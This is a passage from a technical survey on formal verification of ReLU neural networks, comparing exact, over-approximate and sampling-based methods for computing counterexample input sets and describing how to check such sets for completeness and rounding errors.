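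The method needs only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can analyse many input sets at once. To save memory, the program stores only a lower and an upper bound for each input variable, and it estimates these bounds without linear programs. The stored bounds therefore include some of the inputs that a slanted cut removed. With 1,024 sets at a time, property 3 took 1.8 seconds on average on a graphics processor, compared with 4.8 seconds for the fastest setting on an ordinary processor. With one set at a time, the graphics processor was slower.

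Koller and colleagues tested their tool on seven benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024 and matched the best result on three of them. On ACAS Xu, it solved 184 of the 186 cases, two fewer than α-β-CROWN, the best tool in the comparison. The gap was widest on the sentence classifiers, where their tool solved 84.3% of cases and α-β-CROWN solved all of them. Koller and colleagues estimate that their tool would have finished in the top five, which is plausible but rough because they ran it on their own server and took the other tools' results from the competition.

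While the algorithm runs, the sets in its queue and the set it is working on together contain every counter-input, because it discards only inputs it has proved safe. But it stops at the first real counter-input it finds, so it returns either that input or a proof of safety, never the complete set.

### Letting a spurious counterexample choose the neuron

A verifier can replace some of the triangle relaxations with exact splits instead of dividing the input set. The "unknown" result may come from only some of the relaxed neurons, and counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses a spurious counterexample to find them.

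If the search by Demarchi and Guidotti finds no real counter-input, their method takes the input whose output came closest and estimates how much each neuron contributed to that output. It ranks the neurons by this estimate and by the area of their triangles. It then treats a fixed number of neurons in each layer exactly and runs the analysis once more. In the experiments, this did no better than their earlier method, which chose neurons without a counterexample. The second run may still return "unknown".

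The bachelor's thesis *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) repeats the refinement until there is a definite answer. The method starts with every ReLU relaxed and looks for a point where the computed output set overlaps the unsafe set. It traces this point backwards through the network, checking at each step whether the preceding set contains a point that the real network would map to the current one. If the trace reaches the input set, it has found a real counterexample. If it breaks off at a relaxed ReLU, that relaxation introduced the point, so the method replaces the relaxation with an exact split and recomputes everything that follows. The process ends because there are finitely many ReLUs to replace.

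An example from the thesis shows why it matters which neuron the method replaces. A layer of two ReLUs receives

z1 = 1 + 2α1 + α2 and z2 = −1 + α1 + 3α2,

with both coefficients between −1 and 1, and the property requires 2·h2 − h1 to be at most 3. Its true maximum is 2, so the layer is safe. With both ReLUs relaxed, the value can reach 4.5, at α1 = −1 and α2 = 1. There the triangle allows h2 = 2.25, although the true value is 1. The relaxation of h1 does no harm, because a violation needs h1 to be small and the triangle's lower edges are exact. Splitting only at the second ReLU proves the layer safe with two sets, whereas the exact analysis needs four.

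The small network with the threshold at 2.5 needs three sets instead of four. If the verifier splits at h1 and relaxes h2, the half of the square where x1 + x2 is negative has a relaxed output of at most 2, so it is safe. Only the other half needs a split at h2.

Link solves the tracing problems in exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, but early experiments produced counterexamples with hundreds of digits. Two attempts to find shorter ones slowed the solver so much that verification became infeasible. According to the thesis, the method can be faster than exact analysis alone. However, a simpler rule may be enough, since nnenum, another verifier based on star sets, always replaces the first relaxed step. In the comparison by Koller and colleagues, nnenum solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu cases.

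### Over-approximation as a filter for exact analysis

A method that stops at one counterexample input can't supply the complete set, but over-approximation can still speed up computing that set. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses over-approximation to decide which parts of the exact analysis to skip.

The algorithm follows one set at a time through the network. Before each layer, it computes an over-approximation of the network outputs reachable from the current set. If this doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the algorithm discards the current set. Otherwise, it ignores the over-approximation and passes the original set through the layer exactly, splitting it where necessary. It then repeats the process for each resulting piece. When a piece reaches the output, the algorithm extracts its counter-inputs as in the purely exact method.

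The algorithm returns the complete counter-input set. Every piece that reaches the output is exact, so the set includes no safe inputs. The algorithm also misses no counter-inputs, because it discards a set only after proving that the set contains none. A loose over-approximation therefore slows the method without making it less accurate.

The earlier the algorithm can discard a set, the more work it saves, because a set with m undecided ReLUs ahead of it might otherwise split into as many as 2^m pieces. The small network has only one hidden layer, so the algorithm checks only once before the ReLUs whether it can discard the set. If outputs of 3.5 or more are unsafe, it discards the whole square. With a threshold of 2.5 or 1.5, the check saves no work because the algorithm still computes all four pieces.

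The exact part of the method stores polytopes by their vertices, so the over-approximation has to start from vertices too. Each relaxed ReLU would double the number of vertices. The paper's V-zono representation avoids this by storing a few base vertices and a list of vectors to add to or subtract from each one. With m base vertices and n vectors, it represents m·2^n points without listing them. V-zono uses the parallelogram instead of the triangle because the parallelogram has the same height everywhere, so one vector can describe the error for all vertices.

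The guarantee of completeness depends on a reliable safety test. The algorithm can safely discard a set if its over-approximation lies entirely outside one of the unsafe set's sides. The paper explains how to check this, but also says that the program reports "unsafe" only if a single vertex satisfies all the inequalities of the unsafe set. An over-approximation can cross the unsafe set without having a vertex inside it, so a program that followed this description literally could discard real counter-inputs and return an incomplete set.

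The paper reports that the new method is five times faster than the purely exact method and uses half the memory. These figures come from networks that control a simulated rocket landing, each with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. Over 15 test runs, the new method was 4.7 times faster on average and used 64.5% less memory, which is closer to a three-fold reduction than the reported two-fold. In one run, the time fell from 760 seconds to 129 and the peak memory from 42.7 gigabytes to 15.9. The filter may not account for all the memory savings, because following one set at a time also saves memory.

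The new method showed no clear gain on a second set of networks, for a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. It was faster on six of the 11 networks tested, slower on four and equally fast on one. The paper's explanation is that the analysis took too little time for a difference to show. That fits most of these networks, which took under ten seconds, but on the slowest one the filter raised the time from 56.8 seconds to 61.6.

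Unlike a full exact analysis, the filtered one can't be reused for every unsafe set, because it discards sets that are safe for the original unsafe set without computing their outputs. The engineer can still reuse the stored pieces after shrinking the unsafe set, for example by raising a threshold, because the discarded sets remain safe. If the unsafe set grows or moves, the engineer has to run the analysis again.

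## Approximating the counterexample set when it is too large to compute

Filtering saves time, but the verifier still has to compute every piece that might contain a counter-input, and a large network can have far too many such pieces. An engineer may then accept an approximation of C, as long as its errors are of a known kind. The approximation may leave out some counter-inputs, include some safe inputs, or do either with a small probability.

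### Counting violations is harder than finding one

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's counterexample inputs is #P-complete. To keep the count finite, the paper assumes that the inputs lie on a grid, such as all numbers with three decimal places.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. Each asks how many solutions there are to a puzzle whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. NP contains the matching yes-or-no questions, which ask whether there is any solution at all. A #P-complete problem is a #P-hard problem that itself belongs to #P.

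Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count is zero only when there are none. Counting is sometimes much harder. For example, given a list of which workers can do which jobs, a computer can quickly find a way to give each worker a different job, but counting all the ways is #P-hard.

The proof by Marzari and colleagues reuses the translation of 3SAT puzzles into networks. Each solution of the puzzle becomes exactly one counter-input, so counting the counter-inputs counts the solutions. For a single clause, the network outputs 1 for seven of the eight combinations of 0 and 1, one for each of the clause's solutions. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. If the grid also includes fractions, the network needs the building block that Sälzer and Lange used to exclude them.

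A complete list of the counterexamples also gives their number, so listing them is at least as hard as counting them. Like NP-completeness, this result is about the worst case, so an exact analysis can still finish quickly on a particular network, as it did on N2_8.

### Measuring the set without building it

Sometimes the engineer only needs to know how large C is, for example to choose the safer of two networks that both violate a property. Marzari and colleagues give an exact method that works with any complete verifier. For a box of inputs, the method uses the verifier to check whether the box contains a counter-input and whether it contains a safe input. A box with no counter-input is entirely safe, and a box with no safe input is entirely unsafe. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the two checks on each half.

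In the small network, the left half of the square is safe, so the method finishes with it after one cut. It also soon finds that the strip with x1 above 0.75 is entirely unsafe. But some boxes always straddle the slanted edges of the two tips, so the method keeps cutting there until it reaches the grid's resolution. On a grid with two decimal places, 5,876 of the 40,401 points (14.5%) are counter-inputs, slightly more than the 14.06% of the square's area that is unsafe.

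This method took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. With five or ten inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues also developed CountingProVe, which estimates the share of inputs that are counterexamples. It samples some counterexamples, cuts the input box at their median along one input, and keeps one side at random. Each side should contain about half of the counterexamples. After s cuts, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count of its counterexamples, and the program multiplies the result by 2^s.

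For the small network, the median of x1 among the counterexamples is about 0.859. The part of the square where x1 is above this median is entirely unsafe and makes up 7.03% of the square. It contains half the counterexamples, so doubling its share gives 14.06%, which is the correct share for the whole unsafe region.

The median is only an estimate, so the halves are usually uneven. The result is still correct on average, because every counter-input has the same chance, 2^−s, of ending up in the final box. But a single estimate may be far too high, so the program repeats the process t times, divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number, and keeps the lowest result. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. It implies that each reduced estimate is too high with a probability of at most 2^−β, so the lowest of the t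 is too high with a probability of at most 2^−βt.

The lowest result is therefore a lower limit on the true share. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, it is wrong less than 0.8% of the time. Applying the program to the safe inputs gives an upper limit in the same way. (Either limit can fail, so both hold together with a probability of at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues give.)

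On 34 ACAS Xu networks with property 2, CountingProVe took about four hours per network, and its lower and upper limits on the share of allowed inputs that violate the property were 2.8 percentage points apart on average. For N2_7, the limits were 2.35% and 5.22%. For N3_3, they were 0% and 2.54%, which leaves open whether the network is safe, although α-β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that it is. The limits also don't show where the counterexamples are.

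### Bounds from inside and from outside

An inner approximation contains only counter-inputs but may miss some. An outer approximation contains all of them but may include safe inputs. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compute both from linear bounds on the network. For a given box of inputs, they find two linear functions with

A·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ A′·x + b′

for every x in the box. Suppose that outputs of t or more are unsafe. Wherever the lower function reaches t, the network's output does too, so these inputs form an inner approximation. Wherever the upper function stays below t, the output does too. The remaining inputs form an outer approximation. If the unsafe set has several sides, each side gets its own pair of functions, and an input has to pass the test for every side. Both approximations are then polytopes.

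To find the two functions, the program replaces every ReLU whose input z can be positive or negative with two straight lines that bound its output h. The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is h = λz, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the small network, setting λ = 1 for both ReLUs gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1,

which is at least 1.5 whenever x1 is at least 0.75. The inner approximation is therefore the box with x1 between 0.75 and 1 and any x2. Every point in it is a counter-input. Its area is 0.5 and the area of C is 0.5625, so its coverage, the share of C's volume that it captures, is 88.9%.

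Other values of λ give lower coverage. With λ = 1 for h1 and λ = 0 for h2, the bound is y ≥ x1 + x2, and coverage falls to 22.2%. With λ = 0 for both, the bound is y ≥ 0 and the approximation is empty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues choose λ to make the inner approximation as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible, whereas a verifier that only has to prove safety would choose it to get the best bound at the worst point of the box.

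The upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2, so the outer approximation is again the part of the square where x1 is at least −0.5. The program tightens both approximations by splitting the box, either along an input or along the line where a ReLU switches between active and inactive. The table shows the results of the second kind of split for the small network.

| Splits | Inner approximation | Coverage | Outer approximation |
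|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% of the square | 88.9% | 75% of the square |
| at h2 | 13.28% | 94.4% | 37.5% |
| at h2 and h1 | 14.06% | 100% | 14.06% |

After the first split, h2 has a single formula on each side, so only h1 still needs bounds. The inner approximation gains the top tip of C but not the bottom one. After the second split, no approximated ReLU is left, so both sets are exact. In a large network the program can't split at every ReLU, but it can stop after any number of splits and still return valid approximations.

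Calculating the coverage requires the volume of C, which is unknown, so in practice users estimate that volume by running the network on random inputs. Using the volume of the outer approximation instead gives a guaranteed minimum for the coverage, because C can't be larger than the outer approximation. In the small network, this minimum is 12.5/75, or 16.7%, before any splits and 35.4% after the first one. It can be far below the true coverage, but it doesn't depend on random samples.

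Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that better rules for choosing which input to split reduced the computing time to 49.7% of what their earlier method needed for the same precision. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* describes that earlier method, which computed only inner approximations. The group also improved the bounds after a split at a ReLU. Such a split adds a constraint, such as z ≥ 0, that ordinary linear bounds ignore, and including it increased precision by 58.6% on average in a test with handwritten digits.

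PREMAP was still limited to fully connected networks with a moderate number of inputs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced PREMAP2, which extends it to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. PREMAP2 can analyse patch attacks, in which a sticker or a change in lighting obscures part of an image. The allowed inputs vary only within the patch, and PREMAP2 estimates what share of the possible patches satisfies a given property.

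### Closing in with half-spaces

Another way to build an outer approximation is to measure how far C extends in different directions. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, choose a direction c and look for the smallest value of c·x over all counter-inputs. Every counter-input then lies in the half-space where c·x is at least this value. Repeating this for many directions gives a polytope that contains C.

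Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but any lower bound on it also gives a valid half-space. Their method, INVPROP, computes such a bound by turning the unsafe set into a penalty. For the small network and the direction (1, 0), it minimises

x1 + γ(1.5 − y),

where γ is zero or positive. At a counter-input, 1.5 − y is zero or negative, so the penalty never raises the value there, and the minimum over the whole square is a lower bound on x1 for every counter-input. With γ = 0 the bound is −1, the edge of the square. With γ = 1 and the relaxed limit y ≤ x1 + 2, the expression is at least −0.5, so x1 is at least −0.5 for every counter-input. No other γ gives a better bound.

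INVPROP then uses the smaller region to tighten the bounds on every ReLU and repeats the calculation. Ordinary bound propagation goes through the layers once, from first to last. In INVPROP, the unsafe set also affects the earlier layers, so every bound can depend on every other and the program has to make several passes. Kotha and colleagues found that this repeated tightening reduced the volume of the approximation by four orders of magnitude on one control problem.

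Even the best half-spaces can't produce a set smaller than the convex hull of C, which for the small network is the rectangle where x1 is at least 0.5. For a closer approximation, the program divides the input region and approximates each part separately.

Kotha and colleagues tested this on a classifier that can reject unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them. They approximated the set of all inputs it does not reject, which is a non-convex set in the plane, and used a million samples to measure how many times larger the approximation was than the true set.

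| Method | Size relative to the true set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| half-spaces from an exact solver | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP on four quadrants | 1.14 | 12 |

Dividing the region produced a better set than the exact solver did with one region, and was 130 times faster.

An outer approximation contains every counterexample, so an empty one proves that the network is safe. The same bounds can therefore help with ordinary verification. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α-β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. α-β-CROWN alone proved 48 of 116 difficult cases, and the combination proved 54. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to struggle with shapes more complicated than boxes when there are many inputs. Its running time grows with the square of the network's depth if it tightens the bounds at every layer.

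### Accepting boxes by sampling

PREMAP and INVPROP prove every bound they use. If a small error is acceptable, sampling can replace the proofs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, RF-ProVe.

The method first runs the network on random inputs, 20,000 in the paper's experiments, and labels each one as a counter-input or safe. It then trains many decision trees on these labels. Each tree splits the input region along one input at a time, so every leaf is a box. If all the training samples in a leaf are counter-inputs, the box becomes a candidate.

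A leaf with only a few samples may look entirely unsafe by chance. The program therefore draws

n = ln δ / ln R

fresh random inputs from the box and accepts it only if all of them are counter-inputs. R is the share of the box that should be unsafe, and δ is the accepted risk of error. If the true share p is below R, the box passes with probability p^n, which is less than R^n = δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives n = 688 after rounding up.

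In the small network, the box with x1 from 0.75 to 1 always passes because it contains no safe inputs. If its left edge were at 0.749 instead, 0.3% of the box would be safe, and it would pass about 13% of the time. The method allows this because more than 99% of the box would be unsafe. With the edge at 0.7, 13% of the box would be safe, and it would almost never pass.

Adding the largest box that fits into each tip to the left of x1 = 0.75 raises the coverage from 88.9% to 94.4%. No finite number of boxes that contain only counterexamples can reach 100%, because boxes cannot exactly fill a region with slanted edges.

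### What the guarantee covers when there are many boxes

The limit δ applies to each box separately, but a forest can produce thousands of boxes. With trees of depth 5, the depth that Marzari and colleagues used, 2,000 trees can produce up to 32,000 candidates. If 1,000 candidates were just below the required share, δ = 0.001 would give a 63% chance that at least one passes.

The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates and R = 0.99, this raises n from 688 to 1,375, so an overall guarantee requires only about twice as many samples. Marzari and colleagues evidently don't do this. They give a total of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes with R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which fits the formula with δ undivided (1,379 samples per box) but not divided (about 2,760).

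The proof has another gap in the step from single boxes to the whole set. Boxes from different trees can overlap, but the proof adds their volumes as if they didn't. Suppose two boxes of volume 1 share a volume of 0.9, and each has a safe part of volume 0.01 outside the shared region. Each box is 1% safe, but their union has a volume of 1.1 and is 1.8% safe.

The program also doesn't draw fresh samples if a leaf already contains n training samples. The training samples aren't an independent test of the leaf's box, because the tree placed the box's edges to fit them. Drawing fresh samples for every box would remove this problem.

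Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum coverage, but under conditions that their experiments don't meet. The theorem assumes that C consists of boxes of at least a certain size, which doesn't hold even for the small network. It also requires enough training samples to fill every cell of a fine grid. With trees of depth 5 and R = 0.995, two inputs require more than 1.4 million samples, and each further input multiplies that number by 32. The coverage figures in the experiments are therefore based on random sampling.

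### RF-ProVe in practice

The experiments approximated the set of inputs that lead to a particular decision, such as one action of a controller, but the computation is the same for counter-inputs. VCAS is the vertical collision-avoidance system from the earlier comparison with exact preimages. The other three tasks, including the aircraft-formation task Dubins Rejoin, come from reinforcement learning. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75% for the other two.

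| Task | PREMAP: pieces | Coverage | Seconds | RF-ProVe: pieces | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | 66 | 75.5% | 32.4 | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 97 | 75.1% | 85.4 | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The error is the share of the returned set that doesn't lead to the decision. It stayed below the permitted 0.5% on every task, so the gaps in the proof caused no visible problems here. PREMAP has zero error by construction, but it missed the target on Dubins Rejoin. ε-ProVe, an earlier method from the same group, uses a single decision tree. On Dubins Rejoin it produced 4,929 boxes and reached 85% before it ran into memory problems.

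Without the fresh samples, the error on Lunar Lander rose from 0.3% to 3.54% and the number of boxes from 42 to 190, but the program took 20 seconds instead of 59.

Marzari and colleagues left out image classifiers because, they argued, boxes of pixel values mean little for a safety analysis. In a separate test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 75% and the error stayed below the 5% they allowed.

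Some applications can tolerate a few safe inputs in the boxes. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* draws training examples from such boxes and checks each sampled point before using it. A safe input therefore only wastes a sample, but violations in a region the boxes miss could go uncorrected.

### How likely a violation is

Coverage weights all parts of C equally by volume, but a system in use encounters some inputs far more often than others. Suppose x1 and x2 in the small network are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The box with x1 above 0.75 fills 12.5% of the square, but an input has only a 0.13% chance of falling in it. This box contains 88.9% of C's area and more than 99% of the probability of a violation, because inputs in the tips are extremely rare.

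Probabilistic star sets (ProbStars), which the verification tool StarV uses, add such a distribution to an exact analysis by making each coefficient of the input star set a random variable. The same coefficients describe the sets at every layer, so the probability of an unsafe piece is the probability that its coefficients satisfy the predicate. Adding up these probabilities gives the probability of a violation. To save time, the tool can discard pieces whose probability is below a chosen limit, and it then gives a range for the probability of a violation.

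In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that ProbStar works only for ReLU networks and propose a method that also handles other activation functions. It divides the input region into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and uses CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For independent normal inputs, the probability of a box is easy to compute because it is a product with one factor per input. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

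At each step, the program takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples inputs in it. It tends to keep the samples whose outputs are close to the edge of the unsafe set, trains a regression tree on them, and passes the tree's leaves to CROWN. For the small network, cuts at x1 = 0.5, x1 = 0.75 and x2 = ±0.75 leave only two small undecided boxes around the tips, so the probability of a violation is between 0.132% and 0.138%.

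Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar on nine ACAS Xu networks. They call the condition property 2, but the unsafe set they describe, in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, is that of property 3. Their method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided, compared with 4.6% to 12.0% for ProbStar. It took 47 to 386 seconds per network on a GPU, while ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds on a CPU.

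ProbStar was better than the hulls at finding counterexamples. On eight of the nine networks, it proved a higher minimum probability of violation, and on the ninth neither method proved a minimum above zero. On N2_2, for example, ProbStar proved that at least 1.96% of inputs are unsafe, while the hulls proved only 0.84%. The hulls still produced narrower ranges because they proved more of the inputs safe.

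On the rocket-landing benchmark, the hulls left a smaller share undecided than ProbStar in all four tests, but that share still ranged from 8% to 65%. With parallel computing, the hulls were also at least four times faster. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

### The methods side by side

The last column lists the largest cases mentioned above, which are not strict limits.

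| Method | Only counter-inputs? | All counter-inputs? | How is coverage known? | How far does it scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets or face lattices | yes | yes | 100% by proof | ACAS Xu; few image classifiers |
| PREMAP, inner | yes | no | sampling, or a minimum from the outer set | moderate fully connected networks; convolutional ones with PREMAP2 |
| PREMAP, outer | no | yes | 100% by proof; sampling shows the excess | moderate fully connected networks |
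| INVPROP | no | yes | 100% by proof; sampling shows the excess | two-input classifier for sets; 167,000 neurons for safety proofs |
| RF-ProVe | nearly, with high probability for each box | no | sampling | 30 inputs on synthetic data |
| CountingProVe | returns no set | returns no set | estimates only the size of C | ACAS Xu, in about four hours per network |
| ProbStar | yes | only if it discards no pieces | probability of the discarded pieces | nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, with much left undecided |
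| Probabilistic hulls | yes, in the unsafe boxes | only together with the undecided boxes | probability of the undecided boxes | nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, with up to 65% undecided |

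## Checking a counterexample set before relying on it

The proofs behind these methods cover algorithms, but a reported set comes from a program. The program rounds numbers, may contain bugs, and may have read a different version of the network from the one in use. Anyone who has to accept or reject the set should check separately that the listed inputs are unsafe and that no unsafe inputs are missing. Running the network can confirm the first claim but not the second, which depends on the verifier. Finding one unsafe input outside the set is enough to show that it is incomplete.

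### Testing the inputs in the set

An engineer replays a listed input by running the network on it and comparing the output with the unsafe set. One replay per piece is too few. Suppose a bug moves a corner of the small network's top piece from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.7, 0.7), where the output is 1.4, which is safe. One sixth of the enlarged piece is then safe, so a single random point from it has a five-in-six chance of missing the error.

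Running the network on the corners of each polytope in the set is a more reliable check. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. If the network is affine on the polytope, the output at that point is the same weighted average of the corner outputs. So if the unsafe set is also a polytope and contains all the corner outputs, every input in the piece is a counterexample.

The same runs also show whether the network is affine on the triangle. At the correct corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), the first ReLU receives 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the second receives −0.5, 0 and 0. Neither input changes sign, so each ReLU keeps one state throughout the triangle. The outputs are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Apart from rounding error, these three runs prove that every input in the triangle is unsafe. In a deeper network, the engineer has to check the layers in order, because a neuron's input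 is affine on a piece of the set only if all the ReLUs in earlier layers keep one state there.

Checking the corners of each piece suits exact counterexample sets for networks with few inputs. With 30 inputs, a box has more than a billion corners. A piece from an approximate method may also span several linear regions, and then unsafe corners don't guarantee that the interior is unsafe. In either case, the engineer can still test points drawn uniformly at random from the piece. If all n points are unsafe, the engineer can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the piece is safe.

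### Looking for inputs the set has missed

An obvious way to test for missing counterexamples is to draw random inputs from outside the set and check whether any violate the property. If a faulty program reported only the box with x1 above 0.75, the two missing tips would make up about 1.8% of the remaining area, and 100 random inputs would have an 84% chance of hitting at least one of them. The same test would probably miss a much smaller gap.

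Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on their reachable set for the ACAS Xu network N4_7. They drew 2,000 random inputs, and all the outputs lay in the computed set. This gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.15% of the inputs have outputs outside it. But comparing outputs can't show whether the record of inputs is complete. In the small network, the right-hand triangle alone produces every output from 0 to 2, so a program could omit the other three pieces and still pass the test.

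If the verifier has kept all its pieces, including the safe ones, a better test is to check that each random input lies in at least one piece and that the piece's formula gives the network's real output. This can expose a faulty analysis even if none of the random inputs is unsafe.

The engineer can also test inputs just outside each piece. Each one should be safe, outside the allowed region, or part of another listed piece. If the top piece were missing from the small network's set, the engineer would find it by stepping from (0.9, 0.89) to (0.9, 0.91), where the output of 1.81 violates the property. This check can find a missing piece only if it touches a listed one.

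All these tests can only show that the set is incomplete. To show that it is complete, a second verifier has to prove that every allowed input outside the set is safe, preferably with a proof certificate that an independent program can check.

### Where the errors come from

Linear-program solvers accept a constraint that is violated by no more than a small tolerance, often about one millionth. A verifier may therefore keep a piece that is empty. It may also treat a ReLU's input as never negative when it falls very slightly below zero. The verifier then skips a split and uses the wrong formula for a small region of inputs.

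Floating-point rounding can cause larger errors. Suppose one extra layer adds 100,000,000 to the small network's output and the next layer subtracts it. In exact arithmetic, nothing changes. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so adding an output between 0 and 2 has no effect, and the final output is 0 for every input. Two verifiers that are both complete in theory could then make opposite mistakes. One that uses exact arithmetic would report the small network's original counter-inputs for a 32-bit network that has none. One that computes lower and upper bounds in 32 bits, without allowing for rounding, would compute an output of 0 for every input and report that the network is safe, although a 64-bit version violates the property.

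Real networks rarely contain such an extreme step, but small differences do occur between machines. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on other hardware. Some verifiers try to account for rounding. For example, PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on a CPU.

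The verified model may also differ from the deployed one. Someone may have retrained the network, converted it to another file format or reduced its precision to save memory. Verification results also depend on the model of the network's surroundings. In 2020, Tran and colleagues analysed a cruise-control network trained on a linear model of vehicle motion. Under that model, they found the system safe when the car in front started at 29 to 30 metres per second. After they added a small friction term to the model, every case they tested was unsafe.

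Input scaling is easy to overlook. Engineers usually rescale measurements before training, and the verifier receives only the rescaled numbers. Suppose x1 is a speed divided by 20 metres per second, so x1 = 0.75 means 15 metres per second. If the control software divides by 16 instead, the network receives 0.75 at only 12 metres per second. With x2 = 0, speeds from 12 to 15 metres per second are then unsafe, although the set converted to physical units lists them as safe. Replaying points on the network file alone skips the scaling step and won't reveal this error, so at least some replays should start from raw measurements and pass through the deployed software.

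Finally, two programs may read the same property differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files.

### Points on the boundary

Verifiers often return counter-inputs from the edge of the set. Reluplex, for instance, extends the simplex method, which moves between corners of a polytope and can stop at the first one that satisfies all the constraints. For the small network, that corner might be (0.75, 0.75), where y is exactly 1.5. Computers can store 0.75 and 1.5 without rounding, so a replay of this point confirms the violation. But a solver with a tolerance of one millionth might stop at (0.7499995, 0), where the output is 1.499999 and a replay shows that the input is safe.

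With other thresholds, rounding can determine whether a point counts as unsafe, even when the solver has made no error. Suppose outputs of 1.4 or more are unsafe, and take the point (0.7, 0), whose exact output is 1.4. In 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors in 0.7 and 1.4 match, so the point counts as unsafe. If the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic and the comparison uses a 64-bit threshold, the output is about 1.39999998, which is below the threshold, so the point counts as safe.

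The output at (0.9, 0) is 1.8, so with the threshold back at 1.5, no plausible rounding error changes the verdict there. The feasibility test in the extraction step already finds such interior points. It returned (0.75, 0.875) for the top piece, and for the right-hand piece it gives a point with x1 = 5/6 and an output of about 1.67. If the smallest relaxation t that allows a solution is just below zero, the piece is too thin to contain a robust counter-input.

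The engineer can deal with the whole boundary by extracting the set twice, with thresholds slightly above and below the real one. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.0001, inputs with an exact output of 1.5001 or more are certainly unsafe and those below 1.4999 are certainly safe. The doubtful inputs in between make up about 0.006% of the square, so blocking them too would block very few safe inputs.

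The set also depends on whether an output exactly at the threshold counts as unsafe. Changing y ≥ 1.5 to y > 1.5 removes (0.75, 0.75) and the rest of the set's left-hand boundary, but the area stays at 0.5625. At a threshold of 2, where only the square's right-hand edge is unsafe, the same change removes every counterexample, so the network is safe under the new condition.

Linear programs cannot express strict inequalities, so a verifier may replace y > 1.5 with y ≥ 1.5. This adds no area to the counterexample set, but every corner point the verifier returns may have y = 1.5 and so be a false counterexample. Agate, an early-stage verifier in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities.

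### A counterexample that wasn't one

When Yang and colleagues ran Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, it returned an invalid counterexample. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. For the network they call network 17, Reluplex returned an input with the scores −0.00, 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. The first score, for "clear of conflict", is the lowest of the five, so the input does not violate the property.

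That score would have to rise by 0.30 to tie for the highest, so this is not a boundary case. A single replay exposed the mistake, but Yang and colleagues don't give a cause. It probably explains why Reluplex reported violations on 40 networks, while ReluVal and the face-lattice method, which both settled all 45, found violations on 39.

### False "safe" verdicts

A false "safe" verdict is much harder to detect than a false counterexample, because there is no input to replay. In the 2023 competition, Marabou appeared to verify every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no competing tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

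In the 2026 results, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances in that benchmark, while α-β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of other image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 instances, compared with 127 for α-β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method for the networks in the first benchmark, or some of its 200 claimed proofs may be wrong. The organisers' results can't settle this, because no tool found a counterexample in the first benchmark. Its designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

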